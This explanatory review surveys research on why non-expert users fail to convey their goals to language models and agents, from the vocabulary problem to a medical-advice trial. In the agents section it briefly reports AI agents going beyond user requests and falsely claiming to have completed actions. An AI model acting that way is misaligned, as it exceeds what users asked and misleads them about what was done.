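# Why non-expert users fail to state their objectives to language models

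## What it takes to state an objective in a prompt

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to the text it receives. Chat products such as ChatGPT let anyone use one by typing into a box. The text a person types is the prompt, and the result the person wants is the objective. A prompt can leave out part of the objective, or express all of it in words to which the model responds unexpectedly. Older software limited this difficulty with menus and fixed commands, but a chat box accepts any sentence and gives few hints about which ones work.

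Researchers use "non-expert" for people who lack knowledge of the subject they are asking about, of AI, or of both. A cardiologist who has never used a chatbot can describe a heart murmur in the right terms and knows which facts matter, but has little idea how a model will respond to the request. A machine-learning engineer with a rash understands models but may lack the medical terms and may not know which facts matter. A shop assistant with the same rash probably lacks both kinds of knowledge. A finding about one of these groups may therefore not hold for another.

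### One request and several ways for it to fail

Suppose the secretary of a tennis club pastes the membership spreadsheet into a chat window and writes, "make the list not have the same person twice". The model returns a shorter list with mistakes in it. It keeps only the old phone number for Ana Ruiz, who rejoined in March with a new one, and it merges two unrelated members called John Smith into one entry.

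One possible cause is that users know what they want but lack the term that would convey it to the model. Suppose a club secretary asks a model in everyday words to remove repeated people from a list, and the result is wrong. A programmer would have written "deduplicate the list". If that prompt produces the right list, the secretary lacked the right term. But "deduplicate" adds no information about the club, so it doesn't specify what makes two rows the same person or which row to keep.

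A prompt is missing information when it doesn't state, in any wording, a fact or requirement the model needs. "Treat rows with the same email as one person and keep the newest" supplies two such facts in words the secretary already uses. If the two John Smiths have different email addresses and Ana Ruiz kept hers, this instruction gives the right result for all three people.

The fault may also lie with the model. A model has brittle grounding when it does not reliably link an ordinary word to the behaviour people expect from it, so the word has the wrong effect or a synonym changes the result. For example, a model might delete repeated rows when the secretary writes "twice" but only highlight them when the secretary writes "two times". The secretary has left nothing out and knows the words needed. Two measurements are relevant to this problem. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output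 changes when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and later sections report how large it is. The operational semantics of a word is how adding it to a prompt changes a model's output, regardless of the word's dictionary meaning.

A user may also not have decided what they want. Some married couples in the club share an email address. Each couple could be one entry for posting a newsletter, but should be two for a ballot. If the secretary has never thought about couples, they don't yet have an objective to state in the prompt. The prompt looks the same as one that leaves out a fact the user knows. The difference shows only when somebody asks, because a user who left the fact out can answer at once, while an undecided user has to stop and think.

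Four tests can help to tell the three causes apart.

| Test | Vocabulary gap | Missing information | Brittle grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in the technical term and hold the information fixed | Result improves | No reliable gain | Result may get better or worse |
| Add the missing fact in plain words | Little gain, since no fact was missing | Result improves | Any gain depends on the words chosen for the fact |
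| Reword in other everyday words with the same meaning | Result stays poor | Result stays poor on average, though the model's guess may change | Result changes |
| Give the same prompt to a competent human reader | Reader usually understands | Reader has to ask or guess | Reader understands |

The tests are harder to run cleanly than the table suggests, because some technical terms also add information. A programmer might write "deduplicate by email, last write wins", where "last write wins" is jargon for keeping the newest entry. That prompt differs from the secretary's original in both vocabulary and information, so an experimenter who compares the two can't tell which difference caused the improvement. The studies of beginning programmers try to separate vocabulary from information by counting clues, which are single pieces of information about what the requested code must do, and comparing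 pass rates, the share of generated programs that pass all the tests for a task.

The vocabulary gap and brittle grounding also overlap. A model may handle "deduplicate" but fail on a plain description that any office assistant would follow. It is then accurate to say either that the user lacks a word or that the model handles plain words badly. Teaching the user the term would address the first problem, and fixing the model would address the second.

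A third complication is that when a prompt leaves something open, a small change elsewhere in the prompt can alter how the model fills the gap. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle such gaps, using 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). Each prompt stated only some of a task's requirements, and the study checked outputs from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and o3-mini against all of them. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The rate was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather. "Keep the newest" is also conditional, since it matters only when two rows disagree.

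Yang and colleagues found that success on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as success on stated ones. Rewording a prompt is therefore a clean test for brittle grounding only if the original prompt was complete. Otherwise, the result may change because of the missing requirements. The study covered prompts that developers build into products, and Yang and colleagues consider the problem less serious for ordinary users, who need just one satisfactory answer. Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem, because accuracy fell by as much as 19% as the list of requirements grew.

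Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but leaving out details still harms results on newer systems. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested deep research agents, which search for sources over many steps and write a report with citations. For a large proportion of queries, the reports covered less of what the user needed when a single key detail was missing or obscured. Citation precision did not change significantly, even when the researchers removed every key detail. An underspecified query therefore tends to produce a well-sourced report on something slightly different from what the user wanted. Agents that scored higher on complete queries generally lost more points on incomplete ones. They had more points to lose, but the result gives little support to the hope that a more capable model will work out what the user meant.

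People omit parts of an objective even when they have all of it in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which experimenters gave hired annotators a fully specified instruction to convey through a chat interface. The annotators conveyed all of it only 34% of the time.

### How rarely two people choose the same word

Users had trouble finding the words a computer expected before language models existed. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously choose for objects and actions in five areas where someone might use a computer. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20, so a designer who picks one name for a command should expect a new user's first try to miss it at least four times in five.

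The same four researchers had given a fuller account in Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983). Typists described corrections to a marked-up text, students described common objects, New Jersey homemakers classified goods for sale, and cooks chose key words for 188 recipes. The measure was the repeat rate. If people choose word $i$ for an object with probability $p_i$, then the chance that two of them independently choose the same word is

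$$r = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The average $r$ over the objects in each set was 0.07 for the five basic editing operations (0.11 with the same data split into 25 finer ones), 0.12 for common objects, 0.14 for goods for sale and 0.18 for recipes. Even when the same typist met the same sort of correction twice, they used the same verb both times in only 34% of cases.

The formula also gives an upper limit on how well a better choice of name could work. The share of people who use the most popular word cannot exceed the square root of $r$, because the square of that share is one of the terms in the sum. The limit is 0.42 for recipes and 0.27 for the basic editing operations. When the researchers picked the most popular words from half of their data and tried them on the other half, the words matched only 15% to 31% of the time.

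The opening of the 1987 article, quoted in *Topic Maps and the “Vocabulary Problem”* (Durusau, 2010), reports a three- to fivefold gain from rich lists of aliases. But people can use the same word to mean different things. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports from the same work that, in an application with 25 commands, two people who chose the same term meant the same command only 15% of the time. A system that accepts every word therefore still has to determine what each user meant by it.

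The recipe study, with eight cooking teachers, eight intermediate cooks and eight novices, is the most direct check on whether an expert's words would have done better. The experts' key words matched other people's no better than the novices' did. Agreement was 0.32 when novices wrote for novices and 0.11 when experts wrote for experts. Nothing in these results suggests that experts, who know more words, settle on the same one.

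The typists had several words for deleting a line, but the old systems recognised only one, so these figures aren't evidence of a vocabulary gap in the sense used above. A language model accepts "remove", "erase" and "trash" alike, which solves at least the part of the original problem where the computer recognises nothing and returns nothing. The model may still respond differently to each word, which is a question of prompt sensitivity.

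In another part of the 1983 work, the researchers asked 337 university students to describe 50 common items, such as a motorcycle or a magazine, without naming them. The descriptions averaged eight words and were not very precise, yet 25 other people guessed the right item about 80% of the time without a list of possible answers. Descriptions by students with computer training worked no better than the rest (78.5% against 81.2%, not a statistically significant difference). A competent human reader therefore seldom needs the exact term for a familiar thing, which is why the table includes the fourth test. It is less certain that this holds for an unfamiliar database operation.

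All of these participants knew exactly what they were describing because the experimenters had chosen it for them. The Bell System Technical Journal report acknowledges this limitation and leaves aside the "diffuse target" case, in which the user has no clear idea of the target, as too hard to study. The secretary who has not thought about married couples is an example of that case.

### How people make up for poor wording in conversation

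Although two people rarely choose the same word, they manage to understand each other, partly by checking and clarifying what they mean, a process called conversational grounding. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide each contribution to a conversation into a presentation phase, in which one person says something for the other to consider, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says yes, and she then answers no. On their account, he had not succeeded in asking his question until she had checked it. Speaker and listener continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, which is the grounding criterion.

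Clark and Brennan also explain why a sensible person might open with an incomplete request. Speakers try to minimise the total work that both parties do, which the chapter calls the principle of least collaborative effort. Saying something rough and letting the listener help repair it often takes less work than composing a perfect sentence alone. For example, "make the list not have the same person twice" works as an opening with a colleague, who can look at the spreadsheet and ask whether to match people by name or by email.

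A model that answers immediately removes the second half of this procedure. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists patterns that earlier researchers had found to harm grounding between people and AI systems, including a tendency to reply in a single turn and an uneven division of effort that leaves the work of alignment to the person. The format of the reply may also mislead, though this is an inference from the 1991 chapter and not a finding in it. Among people, a relevant next turn counts as good evidence of understanding. A neatly formatted list looks like such a turn, so the secretary may take it as a sign that the model has settled what "the same person" means when it has not.

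Conversation also helps people settle on common words. In one study that Brennan describes, people in different conversations chose the same term for the same common object only 10% of the time. Within a conversation, partners converged on shared terms and often kept using them even when a shorter one would have been enough. People also converged with a computer in a text experiment where a researcher secretly controlled the system's replies. When the system asked whether its term was what users meant, 94% of them adopted it, compared with 37% when the system used its term in an answer without asking. This suggests that a clarifying question can teach users a term they need, as well as collect missing information.

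### The gulf of envisioning

The accounts so far mostly assume that the user has a settled objective. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) begin with how the user forms one. Designers use the term "gulf of execution" for the gap between what a user intends and the actions a system offers. With a language model, the user doesn't have to find the right button, because stating the intention is the action. They think the harder job is to form an intention definite enough to state and to foresee how the model will respond to it. They call this the gulf of envisioning and describe three things a user may not know.

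The user may not know what the task should be. Someone who asks for a one-page summary of a two-page text has not decided which points to keep, and a human writer would make dozens of such choices. Practice does not always help, since people find it hard to spell out the steps of even a familiar task like making a sandwich unless they are doing it. The facts that users leave out of a prompt are often ones they would have noticed only by doing the task themselves.

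The user may not know how to instruct the model. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that people can understand the same meaning phrased in many ways, whereas slight changes of wording can lead a model to produce significantly different output. Their "instruction gap" therefore covers both users who don't know an effective wording and models that respond erratically to ordinary wording. Grouping these problems together is reasonable for designers, who have to help the user either way, but it obscures the distinction that the tests in the table are meant to draw.

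Lastly, the user may not know what output to expect. Planning a piece of writing gives the writer a sense of what a good version would contain. A user who types only the goal skips that step, so they have little to judge the finished text by and may polish the first answer instead of looking for a better one. For example, the secretary who had never considered that two members might share a name has no particular reason to look for the second John Smith.

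Subramonyam and colleagues' argument is theoretical. It rests on earlier work in cognitive psychology and an analysis of three existing interfaces, and it does not measure how often each kind of ignorance spoils a prompt. It does add a second explanation for short prompts. Clark and Brennan hold that people start with a rough request because they expect the listener to help. Subramonyam and colleagues hold that planning in advance is hard work, and that a user who only needs an adequate answer may rationally skip it.

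## Watching non-experts write prompts

The gulf of envisioning is a theory about what users may not know when they write a prompt. To find out what users do, researchers run think-aloud studies, in which they give people a task, record their screens and ask them to say what they are thinking as they work. The recordings capture the prompts people try and their reasons for trying them.

### Fixing one error at a time

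In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave ten people without AI expertise up to an hour each to improve a chatbot that guides a cook through a recipe. The chatbot ran on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, and participants changed its behaviour by editing a prompt in ordinary English. Writing such a prompt is harder than asking a question for oneself, because the instructions have to work in other people's conversations, which the writer never sees.

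The researchers had made a tool for this job, BotDesigner, which let participants collect conversations, mark the bot's errors and rerun old conversations with a new prompt. Participants could then see whether a change had fixed an error and whether it had spoiled a reply that used to be fine.

Participants rarely used them systematically. They usually played the cook and chatted with the bot until it made a mistake, then added an instruction aimed at that mistake and tried again. If the bot no longer made the mistake, they considered the problem solved and went on to the next one. Suppose the bot gives the oven temperature while the cook is still chopping. The participant adds "wait until the user finishes each step", the bot waits, and the participant moves on without learning whether it will also wait when the cook asks a question halfway through.

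Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues give two causes for their participants' difficulties, the first of which is that participants generalised from single trials. One trial is weak evidence because the same instruction can work in one conversation and fail in another. An instruction that works in 60% of conversations has a 60% chance of passing one test, but only about an 8% chance of passing five independent tests. Participants also gave up on approaches after one failure, although an instruction that works in 80% of conversations will fail a single test one time in five.

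Users who test a revised prompt only once also can't tell why it worked, since a new word, a new fact or chance could each explain one good reply. They may then apply the wrong lesson to the next prompt.

Designers of newer tools still treat the habit as a problem. In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026) describe a system that members of an online community use to write prompts for their own bot. They start from the earlier finding that non-experts edit a prompt with one scenario in mind, and warn that such an edit can worsen the bot's behaviour in scenarios the user had already dealt with. Participants using BotDesigner had to gather test conversations themselves, whereas Botender generates test scenarios for its users. This is a sensible response to the habit, but it isn't new evidence of how common the habit is with current models.

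Ten people are too few to establish how common this behavior was in 2022. Most of the ten were also technically literate, as Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues concede. People with less technical experience might test even less, or they might trust one good reply less than a confident programmer does.

### Expectations carried over from instructing people

The second cause is that participants treated the bot like a person they were instructing. They preferred to tell it what to do and were reluctant to show it examples. Someone who wants an encouraging but brief cooking teacher can describe that manner or include a few lines of sample dialogue for the model to imitate. Sample dialogue often steered models of that generation effectively. It also carries information that a description omits, such as how long a brief reply should be and how often the teacher should offer praise. The preference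 for instructions may therefore have left information out of the prompts, although the participants didn't see it that way.

When participants wrote an instruction of the form "Do not say ABC", the bot sometimes said ABC. This may be because a language model generates text that is likely to follow its prompt, and a phrase can become more likely just by appearing there. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the failure is their clearest case of brittle grounding, since any human reader would have understood the instruction. The study used a 2022 model, so it doesn't show how current models handle prohibitions.

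Some participants also added polite phrases to their instructions, as they would with a colleague. This has since become less common, at least in conversations that people choose to share. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations of 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The proportion of requests with a politeness marker such as "please" fell from 16.2% to 10.9%.

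Over the same period, users spelled out less of what they wanted done. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. A user who might once have typed "translate this to English" could now type "to English", or paste in a song without any instruction. Follow-up messages such as "try again" account for part of the drop, because they depend on earlier messages. In opening prompts alone, the share still fell from 67.6% to 55.4%.

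Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users have come to regard the model as good at working out what they mean. If so, users have dropped one habit from human conversation and now rely more on another, leaving the obvious unsaid. But ChatGPT also gained many users between the two years, and the newcomers may write differently. Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations. They also infer, without checking each person, that the people sharing these conversations were ordinary users and not prompt specialists.

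Šekrst and Karlić also did not record whether the replies were good, so the shorter prompts alone are not evidence of more failures. Someone who pastes in an essay with no instruction hasn't said what to do with it, but may be happy with whatever feedback comes back. A preliminary sample from users around r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum where people exchange prompting advice, showed the opposite trend. Šekrst and Karlić also say that ordinary users' prompts lack worked examples, which fits the cooking study, but they did not count how often such examples appeared.

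### Typing questions as if into a search engine

People also bring habits from web search. Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, watched 16 people with little or no knowledge of machine learning use GPT-4 to get help with PowerPoint and Excel. Each person attempted four tasks, such as making an animated project timeline or predicting sales from income with a linear regression. They used GPT-4 alone for two tasks and SoftAIBot for the other two. SoftAIBot was a version of GPT-4 that looked up relevant passages in the software's documentation and suggested improvements to the user's prompt.

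Ten of the 16 participants began with a generic question, such as "how to animate in Microsoft PowerPoint". One of them explained that a vague question was an easy place to start and could be refined later. Clark and Brennan would expect a rough opening like this between two people, but here GPT-4 didn't help to refine it. Participants tried different phrasings, got nearly identical answers and could not understand why. One likely reason is that the new phrasings added no information. Neither "How do I animate in PowerPoint" nor "steps for PowerPoint animation" specifies which shape should move, or where to.

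Four participants went to the other extreme and pasted in the entire task description, sometimes with a sample of the data. Outside a laboratory, users seldom have a written task description to paste, so this strategy was partly a product of the experiment. Their prompts contained far more information, but the participants still had to ask follow-up questions to find the correct steps.

Only two of the 16 participants broke a task into parts and asked about each in turn, and both got the instructions they wanted. One asked SoftAIBot how to make the shapes for the timeline, then how to animate them. Khurana and colleagues present this as an example of successful prompting, but two people are too few to show that splitting the task is why they succeeded. Someone who can divide a PowerPoint task into steps may already know PowerPoint better than the others.

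After each prompt, SoftAIBot displayed a panel of suggestions for improving it, based on guidelines from OpenAI, Microsoft and others, along with a rewritten prompt that the user could adopt unchanged. Five participants used the suggestions. Most of the others called them unnecessary or unhelpful and found it faster to keep revising their own prompts. Seven participants were confident they already knew how to write a prompt. Four pointed out that the model accepted anything they typed, so they could read the answer and then decide whether the prompt needed work.

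Khurana and colleagues compare this to the "active user paradox", an observation from the 1980s that people would rather get on with a task than stop to learn something that would speed it up. The four participants' argument also seems fairly reasonable. With an older command system, a wrong word produced an error message, which gave users an obvious reason to consult the manual. GPT-4 returned fluent steps every time, so these participants had no such reason. The timing of the advice can't have helped, since the panel opened only after the user had pressed "send".

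Some participants believed that the model worked like a search engine, using their keywords to find an answer in a store of data. In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) found a similar pattern of use among people with far more education in their subject. O'Brien surveyed 199 researchers at the University of Michigan in May 2024, then interviewed 14 and examined logs of their work. The researchers often wrote code in several programming languages that they knew only superficially, and they used models instead of documentation to find out which functions existed.

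A search-like question can work well for that purpose. The scientist describes an operation in plain words and the model supplies the function's name, so the scientist doesn't need to know it beforehand. The difficulty is then in checking the answer. The scientists most often ran the code and looked over the output, while some relied on the model's explanation of the code. They were generally confident that they would catch mistakes, but in several logged cases the model had introduced behaviour the user did not intend, which could have affected the science.

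### How often a missing term was the trouble

Participants in the cooking study struggled with how to test a prompt and with instructions that had unexpected effects, but very little of their trouble came from not knowing the right terms. The subject must have helped, since anyone who has cooked has the words to talk about a recipe, and an instruction like "be friendlier" needs no technical vocabulary.

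Khurana and colleagues report that 11 of their 16 participants had difficulty when seeking software help because they did not know the software's terms for what they wanted. They identify this with the vocabulary problem that Furnas and colleagues described in 1987. This difficulty was most common with PowerPoint. One participant tried "flip" and "move", spent a long time looking for the right menu, and could not tell whether the prompt, the computer or the answer was at fault.

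The experimenters' choice of tasks probably affected this number. The brief for one Excel task contained the term "linear regression", so participants could copy it. For the PowerPoint timeline, participants saw a picture of the result and had to describe it in their own words. The questionnaires also suggest less difficulty than the researchers' analysis does. On the whole, participants did not rate prompts as hard to write, and only a few reported trouble finding the right words for the PowerPoint tasks. Both can be true, because a person who receives a confident answer has little reason to suspect that a word was wrong.

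Khurana and colleagues reproduce an exchange that shows why it is hard to blame the user's vocabulary alone. A participant asked GPT-4 how to make a shape move from the top of the slide to the lower middle and back up, "almost like a zigzag". GPT-4 recommended a motion path, supplying the PowerPoint term that the participant lacked. The instructions still failed because they told the participant to select a "zigzag" option from the menu, and according to Khurana and colleagues the application had no such option.

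A better assistant didn't solve the participants' problems either. The researchers scored each version's advice and how much of each task people completed with it.

| Average score | PowerPoint, GPT-4 alone | PowerPoint, SoftAIBot | Excel, GPT-4 alone | Excel, SoftAIBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the advice | 37.5% | 64.4% | 45% | 65.7% |
| Relevance of the advice | 44.4% | 74.7% | 55.4% | 78.2% |
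| Share of the task completed | 35% | 45% | 40% | 55% |

The differences in accuracy and relevance were statistically significant, but those in completion were not. Nobody finished a whole task with either version. Completion was somewhat higher with SoftAIBot in both applications, and with only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even so, much of the failure came after the prompt. Participants had trouble finding the menus the instructions mentioned, even when the instructions were correct, and several wanted screenshots or a video.

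Participants were also slow to suspect the model. Ten could not find anything in the application that matched its incorrect instructions, and people tended to blame their own unfamiliarity with the software. Only three recognised that the model's output might be untrue. One asked, "Because it is AI, how can it be wrong?" Khurana and colleagues conclude that participants couldn't recognise the difference in quality between SoftAIBot and GPT-4 alone. That is a little too strong, because 14 people trusted SoftAIBot on the PowerPoint tasks and only four trusted GPT-4 alone. They seem to have noticed a difference without being able to say which steps were wrong.

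Think-aloud sessions don't show which change to a prompt would have worked. That would take a controlled test, such as replacing "flip" and "move" with "motion path" and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. In these sessions, participants change whatever they like, and their explanations are guesses. The 11 participants visibly struggled for a term, but having it might have helped fewer of them.

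### From chatbots to agents

In newer products called agents, a language model responds to a prompt by carrying out a task over many steps, for example by operating a web browser, instead of only writing a reply. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) held hour-long sessions with 31 people, who used either OpenAI's Operator or Manus, a general-purpose agent. Each person attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Most participants used chatbots frequently, but none had used an agent.

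Participants generally completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, and many were impressed. One had expected to provide source material for the slides and was delighted when the agent did the research itself. Participants had much less trouble getting the model to follow plain instructions than those in the cooking study, a change from 2022.

Participants still didn't know how much to write. Some packed every detail into the first prompt in case the agent went astray. Others gave it only the first step, planning to continue from there, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Asking for one step at a time had worked for the two successful participants in the software study, so advice that suits a chatbot may mislead someone using an agent. Shome and colleagues call users' hesitation over prompts "prompt gambling", because users feared that a poorly judged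 prompt would set off a lot of unwanted work.

Trial and error also persisted in a different form. When the first result was poor, several participants thought starting again would be quicker than asking for corrections. One of them had asked for a block of text to be removed from a slide, and this seemed to take longer than creating the other seven slides.

The trouble in these sessions again came more from missing information than from missing terms. One participant asked for a slide deck about bats and received a series of photographs with hardly any text, which would have suited a speaker who already knew the subject, but this participant didn't. Another complained that the agent had never asked whether the hotel room should have one bed or two. People who wanted to choose their own flights were weighing stops, departure times and frequent-flyer miles against each other. They knew the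 word for each of these, but struggled to write down how one preference depended on the others. A participant said of the agent, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

Some of the remaining complaints were about the difficulty of putting preferences into words. Participants wanted "better images" or slides that were "less text-heavy", and doubted that they could explain their criteria in a way the agent would understand. A graphic designer might have had more precise terms, but the participants also may not have decided what would make an image better until they saw one they liked.

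The study had no chatbot condition, so it can't show that agents caused any of these problems. Both products have also changed since, and OpenAI has merged Operator into ChatGPT Agent. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into an operational error, such as a website blocking the agent, which would have made it harder for them to tell whether the prompt was at fault. Many didn't realise an error had occurred.

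Experience does not seem to remove the difficulty either. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) analysed 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 4,367 that described an agent carrying out a task in ways its user had not expected, such as going beyond the request or claiming to have done something it had not. They point out that a short instruction such as "fix a piece of code" necessarily leaves the agent to decide how to do the work. It is unclear from the posts how many of these failures a fuller prompt would have prevented, and an agent that falsely reports its own actions is at fault regardless of how well the user wrote the prompt.

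Mittal and colleagues also questioned 73 experienced users of agents. The failures these users rated most severe were the ones they thought hardest to notice. People who had already experienced a given failure rated it easier to notice than people who had not. When asked to recall failures from memory, the users often forgot whole kinds that they recognised after reading a concrete description.

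## A randomized trial with members of the public seeking medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial that gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and gave the same scenarios directly to the models those people were using. The trial could therefore compare how well the models did with and without a person in between. Think-aloud sessions show people struggling with prompts, but they can't provide that comparison.

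Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses that might arise at home, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care up to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. The conditions listed for this scenario included meningitis and subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain).

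Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and named all the conditions they considered relevant. The researchers counted a participant's answer on conditions as correct if it included at least one that the doctors had listed.

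"Non-expert" here means a member of the general public. The researchers matched each group to UK demographics and did not select people for their knowledge of medicine or AI.

Participants who failed to mention a symptom, such as the stiff neck, were unlikely to have lacked the words for it. The researchers chose common conditions with symptoms that people can describe without medical terms, and participants had just read those symptoms in plain English.

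The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control group than among participants with a model. Participants chose the right level of care in about 43% of cases, with no significant difference between any model group and the control group, and all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the illness was. The models alone chose the right level in only 56.3% of cases. They were much better at naming conditions, so the results on that task make it easier to see where correct answers were lost.

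### Where the relevant condition was lost

Bean and colleagues measured how often a relevant condition appeared when the model received the full scenario, when it talked to a participant, and when the participant gave a final answer. They report the figure for final answers as an upper limit that holds for every model. The two bottom rows are calculated by subtraction.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Average |
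|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 68.6% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Points lost by the end of the conversation | 29.0 | 32.2 | 17.6 | 26.3 |
| Points lost between conversation and answer | over 31.2 | over 32.5 | over 38.7 | over 34.1 |

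On average, the rate fell by more than 60.4 points, and at least 34.1 of those points, or 56%, were lost after the model had named a relevant condition. More than half of the drop also came after that point for each model separately, though only just for Llama 3. The true share may be higher, since the rate for final answers could have been well below 34.5%.

More than half of the loss was therefore not a failure of prompting, because the participants had told the model enough for it to name a condition on the doctors' list but then left that condition out. A better prompt might still have produced a clearer reply.

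One reason is that the models usually suggested wrong conditions alongside the relevant one. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

Some participants may also have noticed the right condition but not bothered to type it. The control group answered the same question, so this could lower every group's scores. It doesn't readily explain why people with a model scored lower than people with a search engine.

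### What participants told the models, and what the models made of it

The remaining loss, about 26 points on average, occurred before any relevant condition had come up. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in 7 of these conversations, sometimes because the model asked, but not in the other 9.

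A sample of 30 gives only a rough estimate. The true share of incomplete openings could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%.

One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The scenarios also included details irrelevant to the illness, so participants had to decide for themselves what to mention. Doctors make much of that decision for patients by asking questions.

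Some people who use chatbots for their health know they may be leaving something out. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 6 of 15 participants worried that opening with their worst symptoms would make them neglect other key information. Four used a method from past clinic visits. One listed all the symptoms, then when they started and how severe they were, because doctors usually ask about that.

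Participants also asked the models different questions from the one the researchers had asked. When the researchers gave a model a scenario directly, they told it to name all relevant conditions. A participant might instead ask what to do about a headache, and the model could answer without naming any condition. Several participants asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited the reply. Some of the 26 points may therefore have been lost because participants never asked for the conditions they would have to report, even when they described the symptoms well.

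The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model first gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario ("pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other). One model gave a participant in the UK part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, recommended calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line. Participants could sometimes correct a model. In a conversation about renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, and the participant steered it to the correct conclusion.

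In the wider set of conversations, two people described the headache scenario to GPT-4o in very similar messages, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got the advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

The two messages differed in content as well as wording, so brittle grounding may not be the only explanation for the different answers. Only one of the two people said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a warning sign of a bleed around the brain. Chance may also have contributed, since a model can answer the same message differently each time. The advice to stay in a dark room was still bad, because a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. A nurse who heard those symptoms would be very unlikely to recommend a dark room without asking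 anything else.

Thirty conversations are too few to estimate how many of the 26 points are due to participants' omissions and how many to models' errors. Separating the two would require an experiment that reran the models after adding the missing symptoms to participants' messages and changing nothing else.

### Why simulated patients were a poor substitute

Trials with 1,298 people are slow and expensive, so developers often test medical chatbots on exam questions or with a second model that simulates the patient. Bean and colleagues checked whether either method would have predicted their results.

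A model's high score on medical exam questions did not ensure that participants using it did well. The researchers took 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while participants using it scored below 20% on the scenario itself.

The researchers simulated patients by telling GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use lay language and keep its messages reasonably short. It consulted each of the three models ten times about each scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both well above the rates for human participants.

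The larger problem was that simulated patients did not struggle with the same scenarios as people. If they had, plotting human scores against simulated scores would give a line with a slope near 1. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. For choosing the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, with wide margins of error.

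Part of the explanation is that the simulated patients barely differed from one another. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten patients chose the right level of care or none did. The ten were all GPT-4o with the same instructions, whereas real participants mention different symptoms and draw different conclusions from the reply. Telling GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge also doesn't remove what it has learned. It may still have chosen the most informative symptoms to report and recognised the best suggestion, though the trial did not test this.

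Even so, the simulated patients' 60.7% is far below the 94.9% that the models achieved with the full scenario. Performance fell in conversation even when no human took part, so it would be unfair to blame careless users for the whole drop in the trial.

### Imagined illness and older models

The participants were not ill. They earned £2.25 for taking part and had none of the fear or discomfort that might make a sick person more thorough or more muddled. They could report only what the scenario contained, while a real patient can press on a sore spot or remember a similar episode. But the scenario had already gathered the symptoms into one text, and a real patient has to notice them first. It isn't clear whether these differences made the task easier or harder on balance.

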